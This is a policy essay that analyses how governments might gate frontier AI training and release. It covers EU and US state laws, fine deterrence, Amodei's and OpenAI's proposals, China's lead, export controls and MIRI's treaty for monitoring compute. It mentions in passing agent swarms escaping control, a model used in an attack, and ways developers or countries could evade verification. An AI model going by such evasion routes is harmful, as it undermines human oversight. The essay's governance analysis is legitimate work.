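Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

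The American laws rely on disclosure. California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the law's other requirements, and ZwillGen (2025) notes that large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same design. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

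Illinois followed in July 2026 with a slightly stricter law. It requires annual independent audits, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its next model is safe to train.

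Illinois also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, so this requirement is not a safety gate. A developer without a current statement risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose.

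A more useful provision fines a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If a developer's framework includes a hold at some threshold, the hold becomes a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law gives a unilateral gate some legal force but doesn't require other developers to adopt it. It also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

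SB 813 requires a California agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating independent verification organisations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law puts no duty on developers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. The verification organisations could one day run the common test that a gate needs, but neither law requires a developer to stop if it fails the test.

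Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' rules amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate in all three. That is probably right for disclosure, because a developer that publishes a framework for California loses little by showing it to Illinois, and its large rivals must publish one too.

### Eleven days of revenue

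For a breach of its rules on general-purpose models, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The maximum percentage fine equals about eleven days of revenue for a company of any size. If the Commission catches half of all breaches, the expected cost is about five and a half days. The Act counts the previous year's turnover, so a growing company pays a smaller share of its current revenue. If revenue has tripled since then, the fine equals less than four days of current sales.

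American states cap their penalties at fixed sums, which matter least to the largest developers. California's limit is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists Illinois's limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so it took in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 24 minutes. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the same fines equal about 18 hours and a little over two days of revenue.

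A fine deters a breach only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain. As a rough estimate from Gan's model, a month's head start among three evenly matched developers is worth about 2.5 per cent of the total value each expects to earn. For a company worth 20 times its annual revenue, that is half a year's revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue is only eleven days' worth. The fine would outweigh the head start only if the company were worth less than 1.2 times its annual revenue, or less than 0.6 times if the regulator missed half of all breaches.

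Gan's figure for the value of a month gained could be far off. But for a company valued at 20 times revenue, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would match the gain only if a month were worth about a seventeenth of that figure. Lawmakers could raise the fine, but at that valuation, with half of breaches caught, it would have to exceed a year's revenue for every month gained, which few companies could pay and few courts would order.

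A regulator with the power to halt work can take back the time directly. Suppose a developer skips a required wait and gains a lead of *L* weeks. The regulator catches it with probability *p* and then stops it for *H* weeks. On average the developer gains *L* − *pH* weeks, so the breach does not pay if

*H* > *L*/*p*.

A developer that gained six weeks by breaking the law, with a one-in-two risk of being caught, should face a hold of more than twelve weeks. Setting the penalty this way doesn't require estimating what the lead was worth in dollars. The hold would have to cover internal research too, since a developer that could keep running experiments would lose less than the full twelve weeks. Unlike a fine, which comes afterwards, a power to halt work can also stop dangerous work before it does harm.

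### Amodei's law and OpenAI's standards

Amodei has moved in stages towards supporting government power over model releases. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that America regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He thought it was too early for anything much stricter.

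By 30 November the head of Anthropic wanted the gate to cover training as well. His five principles for legislation were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a pace of development tied to safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

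Altman and Brockman published their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two plans differ mainly in who would enforce them:

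| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Federal law | Standards shared by developers |
| Reason to stop | Capability has outrun safeguards | Safeguards are inadequate for the next threshold |
| Measure | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Who verifies | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
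| Result of failure | An agency can block training or deployment | Not specified |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days | None proposed |

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a "control rod" in a reactor. If each much stronger model had to wait that long before helping to build the next, there could be at most four to six generations a year, however fast the models worked. The 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would allow 26, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the company may lengthen it.

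A developer might avoid the legally required wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied to jumps of five points on some capability index, a developer that improved its models by four points at a time would never have to wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that went through a full wait, so that two four-point steps would count as an eight-point jump.

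OpenAI's proposed yardstick, perplexity, has a different weakness. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to one in two would lower the score to 2. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and will publish its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity.

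OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A legal trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore stop one developer and miss another whose model was just as dangerous. Amodei still welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and it could be useful as one test among several.

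Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's unilateral pause in September had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that common standards were meant to keep careful developers from falling behind. But standards that don't specify a verifier or a penalty would leave a careful developer in much the same position.

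OpenAI has made more specific proposals about government's role before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment, perhaps with a yearly limit on the growth of capability. In June 2026 the company proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and having it measure recursive self-improvement. Given these proposals, it would be hard for OpenAI to object in principle to a public body checking the thresholds.

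Amodei's plan is also incomplete. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and outside tests but doubts that Congress could write reporting requirements that a reluctant developer would find hard to game. A power to block training would help, because a regulator that found a report evasive could refuse to let the training run begin.

### Congress and the states

The Republican-led Congress passed no law binding every domestic developer. The November midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought the new majorities could push through a bill, though the White House might respond coldly.

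A president's veto would be hard to overcome. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need 31 more in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster.

The bills before Congress differ widely. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the bill would give regulators much better information but no power to order a hold. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but that power would not cover training.

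Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, by permanently banning superintelligent AI. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar says Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would bind every domestic developer equally, but a regulator would still need a way to tell that a training run was about to produce a banned system. At the other extreme, the Center for American Progress' critical *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* says the Act would allow broad federal deregulation.

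Any federal bill must also settle whether it preempts, or overrides, state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Amodei called "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. Lotz reported that Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Trahan's revised bill would override only weaker state laws. The changes may lose her the support of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted them by the end of November.

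Supporters of preemption make a fair argument for uniformity, since fifty states could write fifty different tests. But differences between states' release rules do little to undermine a common standard. If every frontier developer sells in Illinois, the strictest state's standard applies to all of them. State and federal laws could still duplicate work, which Illinois can reduce by designating a federal law with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting and audit rules. A developer that follows the designated law then counts as complying with the state one.

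A company can sell everywhere while training in one place, so a state that halted training runs might bind only the developers with data centres there. Developers that train elsewhere would gain from the state's caution. A power to stop training therefore suits Congress better than a state, and Congress could create it without cancelling the states' disclosure rules.

### Objections to a power to stop development

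Amodei's campaign has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). One reason is the suspicion that he is asking for rules that suit his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that everything in Amodei's first essay would benefit Anthropic. He was particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one.

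Much of this is an argument for a stronger law. Karpf notes that the government requires banks to have supervisors inside them and backs those supervisors with large fines, and he objects to monitors who lack that force. Amodei's later proposals, from November, would give monitors some of it. Congress could also pay examiners properly. A hundred examiners at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about five hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the Illinois law already makes large developers cover the cost of administering it. Better pay would not stop a regulator from gradually adopting the industry's way of thinking, so the law should also limit how soon examiners can work for a company they inspected.

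Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, considers the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the regulator's standard is too strict, every developer waits and the public gets useful products later, but no company gains on another. If the regulator wrongly holds one developer for six weeks, that developer loses most of a two-month lead over its rivals, so fast appeals matter most in this case.

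A regulator can also approve a dangerous model by mistake, and developers might then take less care because they have official permission, which is a good reason to keep liability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the safety law, so a permit would not protect a developer that knew about a fault the examiners missed.

Political misuse is a more serious worry. In November, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and they did. That had nothing to do with model safety, but an administration willing to intervene in a company's choice of leader might also pressure an agency to delay a critic's model or approve a friend's. In making this complaint, Le Pogam overlooks the proposal in Amodei's June essay to limit the power to four named risks and add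 safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

A short list of permitted grounds for blocking a model would stop an agency from blocking one because of its political opinions. It would not stop the agency from being lenient with some developers, which may be harder to notice because a favoured developer will not appeal against its own approval. The agency should therefore have to publish its reasons for approving a model as well as for blocking one, and a competitor or an outside evaluator should be able to challenge those reasons. Fixed terms for the people who make these decisions would also make them harder to threaten.

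Some developers will fall below any threshold. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a significant level of capability from licences and audits, which makes sense while their models are weak. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A start-up could then build a model as dangerous as today's largest without reaching the American threshold. A law could address this by letting regulators designate models below the threshold, as the EU does, or by requiring a yearly review of the threshold.

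Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need a gate before release because an order to withdraw one does little once thousands of people have copies. The Illinois definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, so the reporting duties apply to developers of open-weight models. But they are allowed to publish the required report at the same time as the model.

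The remaining difficulty is finding enough competent people to run the gate in time. California has given itself until 2028 just to organise the designation of verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's June proposals on similar grounds, because they read as a list of duties when many depend on other steps coming first. Verifiers also need their own computing power. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

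The caseload should be manageable because there are few frontier developers. If five developers each finished four models a year that were much stronger than their predecessors, and each review took 75 days, the agency would have about four reviews open at a time. Each might need 25 examiners, and a $40 million salary budget would cover them. Computing power for the tests would cost extra. The caseload would grow quickly if the law also covered every small update, so Congress would have to reserve full reviews for large jumps in capability and let the agency check a sample of the rest.

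## Developers beyond the regulator's borders

A federal gate would stop American developers from gaining on one another by skipping a wait, but a developer in China, which the gate would not bind, would gain on all of them. The government would then worry about other countries as each company now worries about its rivals. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) recounts that Amodei accepted this in his first essay on pacing, where he argued that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more.

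The national lead, the time the best foreign developers need to match the best domestic ones, limits how long a gate can hold without foreign agreement.

### How long the lead would last

Independent measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones are near the bottom of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. Epoch AI puts the average gap at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the gap was "several months or more".

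But Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure and estimates a gap of nine months. The gap does not seem to have changed much. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reported that in early 2025 Amodei judged a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

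Suppose that American developers produce three generations of frontier models a year, and that the law makes each generation wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next. If American progress stopped completely during every wait and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the United States would lose 180 to 270 days a year. The lead would run out after these times:

| Lead at the start | With 60-day waits | With 90-day waits |
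|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 16 months |

The real loss should be smaller than six to nine months, because three generations and three complete stops do not fit into a year. A generation that takes four months of work would take six months with a 60-day wait and about seven with a 90-day wait. Developers would produce two generations a year or slightly fewer, and lose four to five months of progress.

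Researchers could also keep using the previous model during a wait. If the new one would have made them a fifth faster, a 60-day wait sets them back 10 days and a 90-day wait sets them back 15. With three waits a year, they lose 30 to 45 days, and a six-month lead lasts four to six years. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 90 to 135 days a year, and the same lead lasts between 16 months and two years. The gate therefore delays developers more as AI takes over more of AI research, which is also when the gate is most needed.

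The estimate of 180 to 270 days is an upper bound only for the rule as Amodei proposed it. The lead could run out sooner if a regulator extended the waits, or if Chinese developers automated their own research without waiting.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The table also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts this, and compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. They train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. They can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. The training data and practice environments they buy have become cheaper since the leaders first bought them.

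The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years.

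These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. A law that halved the computing power American developers used for frontier research would cut the 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still offset six and a half months, the actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to a little over three. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

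Delaying releases should reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held every new model for another six months before release, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese models would probably stay the same and might grow.

Amodei's proposed wait restricts a new model's use in research but not its sale. A Chinese competitor could therefore buy access through an intermediary and use the model to write training code for its own next system while the American developer's researchers were still waiting to use it. To prevent this, the law would have to delay general release as well, or at least restrict who could use the model for AI research during the wait.

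American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a coding agent still has to show its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and that a Chinese developer can learn from those. Chinese models also appear to be closest to American ones in coding, which is a problem for a gate on automated research because that research relies on coding.

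A follower can use distillation to catch up with a leader, but not to pass it by much. Once the best Chinese developer caught up, it would have to do more of the expensive work itself, with far fewer chips. thezvi, who is less worried than Amodei about the Chinese threat, doubts that China would then push the frontier much further.

### When Russia approved a vaccine first

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the pandemic. On 11 August 2020, Russia registered Sputnik V, a Covid-19 vaccine, after early trials in 76 people and before its large trial had enrolled anyone. President Putin called it the world's first registered coronavirus vaccine.

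The FDA did not lower its standard in response. In October it told manufacturers it wanted at least two months of follow-up for at least half the participants in a large trial. It authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December, four months after Russia. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 but never recommended approval. Brazil's regulator refused imports that April because important data were missing, then accepted limited imports with conditions in June.

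These regulators could hold out because a company needed their permission to sell in their markets. Hungary, however, used Sputnik V under its own emergency powers although the European agency had not approved it. The vaccine also seems to have worked. Interim results in *The Lancet* put its efficacy at 91.6 per cent, though outside scientists questioned the data. But early approval in Russia did not allow the vaccine to take sales from competitors in the United States.

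Companies also move early trials to countries where they can start sooner. In Australia, most trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the national regulator. A company that runs its first trial there can avoid the FDA's 30-day review beforehand, but it still needs the agency's approval to sell in the United States.

The FDA can keep a drug tested abroad off the American market, as it did with sintilimab, a cancer drug that Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent wanted to sell to American lung-cancer patients. Their main trial had taken place only in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial relevant to American patients, and the agency rejected the application the following month.

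Controlling market access works for drugs because a drug earns its developer little until patients can buy it. A frontier model, however, can be valuable before anyone outside the company has used it. Russia's early approval of Sputnik V did not help its laboratories invent the next vaccine faster, but a Chinese developer could use an unreleased model to build a better one. The United States could lose its lead in AI even if its regulator kept both models off the American market.

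### Refusing access to the market

A country could nevertheless require foreign developers to pass the same tests as domestic ones before selling to its residents. Its regulator would learn what the tests showed about the submitted models. It could also ask about training and internal use, much as the FDA asks about trials abroad, and reject any applicant that would not let inspectors check its answers.

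Banning sales in its own market would give a regulator little leverage over developers that earn most of their money elsewhere. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of them give their best models away. Those companies would lose little if a foreign government banned the sale of these models.

Open-weight models are also hard to keep out. Kumari cites figures from *Fortune* that put Chinese open models at 41 per cent of last year's Hugging Face downloads, ahead of American ones. Companies such as Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models. A law could probably stop large companies from using a banned model, because they have lawyers and auditors, but it would do much less to stop a criminal who had already downloaded a copy.

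Regulators can use market access most effectively against a foreign developer that wants to become a global business. If the United States, the European Union and Japan required the same tests for entry, such a company would have a strong reason to pass them. But it would not have the same reason to stop using an untested model at home unless the regulators also made inspection of its internal work a condition of entry.

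### Keeping chips out

Export controls act on a developer's supplies instead of its sales. The United States and its allies can refuse to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, which limits how many large models a Chinese company can train and how many experiments it can run. Export controls alone do not show what the company is doing with the chips it has. They therefore cannot apply a safety gate to a foreign developer, but they can widen the national lead, which allows a longer gate at home.

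The United States has a large advantage in hardware. Kumari cites a White House report that 74 per cent of the world's computing power is in the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even so, Anthropic describes Chinese developers' models as "not far behind" in intelligence.

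Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies can get around the export controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes chip smuggling through Southeast Asia and Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres there. Rules on shipments to China don't cover the rented chips because they never enter the country. To control rentals, the United States would have to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs, and persuade the host countries to enforce these requirements.

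China can also retaliate, because it supplies rare earths that American industry needs for precision-guided missiles and drones, as well as many components for American data centres. President Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China a less advanced one, Nvidia's H200. Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own chip industry, so the controls may also be speeding up China's progress towards no longer needing American chips.

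Amodei believes that tighter controls and better protection against theft could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. thezvi reports that he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but not chips that Chinese companies had rented legally.

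### Watching large computing sites

To know whether a foreign developer had stopped at a gate, a government would need to see how the developer used its chips. The most detailed plan for this is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe.

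Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. Under the MIRI plan, governments would trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would inspect suspicious sites. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of these visits, but the technology is still at an early stage.

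The plan would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, so 16 running at half that speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, above which the plan would ban training. They would take about a week to reach 10^22, the size at which a developer would have to seek approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would make the largest runs impractical to hide, but not medium-sized ones.

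A developer could try to hide chips in many small sites or put them in a secret state facility. Better algorithms would make this easier. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the MIRI researchers consider undesirable even if possible.

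Monitoring also cannot stop a government that decides to break the rules openly. A site with 100,000 H100s working at half speed could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26 in about twelve days. If a country expelled the inspectors from such a site, others would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they want to preserve the safe use of existing AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give the world a decade's warning, but it would end that use.

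### A treaty with its own gate

The MIRI plan combines a draft treaty with a monitoring system. Its central rule, a very strict staged gate, would stop large-scale training and the research behind it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and almost every other country would eventually join.

| Part of the treaty | Rule | How the coalition would detect a breach | How a country might evade it |
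|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Inspection of chips at registered sites | Hidden chips, or methods that need less computing power |
| Chips | At most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Supply records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence | Chips that nobody located |
| Research | No work on more capable general models, or that would undermine verification | Interviews, whistleblowers and checks on training methods | A small secret team |
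| Countries that stay out | Export controls, then sanctions and stronger action against dangerous projects | Intelligence | Domestic chipmaking |

The treaty's training limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Some existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model would need. Existing models could stay in use, and the treaty would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

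The proposed ban includes research because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on computing power, sometimes suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so monitoring it might be possible. Enforcing the ban would still require governments to track scientists and tell them which questions not to study.

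The conditions for ending the halt are open to debate. They might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global supervision. Deciding whether to end the halt is far harder than deciding whether to approve a drug, because the FDA can compare a trial with hundreds of earlier ones, while nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence.

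Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up the American lead. They propose working toward it through confidence-building and transparency measures. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both paused.

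Amodei considers smaller agreements more realistic. By Kumari's account, the easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would have countries test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder still to agree on, because a country that cheated could gain so much. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

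A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might meet the second condition, because a country would gain little by breaking it. A shared 90-day wait would probably need verification. Secretly skipping one wait gains a country at most three months, but skipping every wait could gain it several months a year, and each gain might help it achieve the next.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

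The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to resume talks. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

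In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for the incident hotline but still described coordination with China as something for the United States to pursue. A hotline could help if a swarm of agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. But it relies on each government to report what it knows, and it does not limit training or let anyone inspect a data centre. It would fall under the confidence-building stage of the MIRI plan.

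Amodei is unsure that a shared speed limit on AI development is possible. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that he told CBS in September that being first would bring very great military advantages, but that the countries should still try. The commentary describes this as part of an American habit of bringing China into every argument about slowing down. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American offer would notice that it came with a demand for tighter chip controls.

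### Whether a national gate gives away the lead

President Trump opposes a slowdown because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month matters. If powerful AI brings a lasting military advantage, a country that waits could lose that advantage permanently, and would then have little to offer in negotiations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead and then give up part of it for safety, while using its strength to set up an international regime.

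Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept American terms. The United States would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for safety work. They argue that a race could end in defeat, in war or in people losing control of AI, and that no country wants its rival to lose control either.

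Some question whether China is racing. It has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and its public statements do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of following one or two years behind and applying AI widely in factories and weapons. On this view, American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one, while visible restraint would make an agreement easier.

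This evidence is weaker than it looks, because public behaviour is a poor guide to a secret programme, and a government content to follow might change its mind once it had a chance to lead. But the opposing argument, that a country must get ahead before it regulates, has an equally serious flaw. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, she argues, the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

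A short gate looks workable even without Chinese agreement. As long as each new model speeds up research by only a fifth, a country seven to nine months ahead can sustain three 90-day waits a year for several years. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing a deal with China.

A gate that adds only a short delay may not reduce the danger enough, however. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the whole American lead at less than that. In Gan's model, even a common rule left a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe if it could add no more than twelve months. A delay of several years would almost certainly require China to stop too.

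The United States could begin with the short gate as an offer to China. Congress might set a 60-day wait that would lengthen if China adopted a similar one and let inspectors confirm it, and that would lapse if the measured US lead fell below, say, three months. The lapse provision would be a competitor clause for a whole country, and it would share the weakness of Anthropic's because officials who disliked the gate would have a reason to underestimate the lead. Congress could make underestimating it harder by choosing the tests in advance and having a body with no part in deciding whether to race measure the lead. It would also have to decide how to count unreleased models, because a Chinese developer that kept its best model secret would look further behind than it was.
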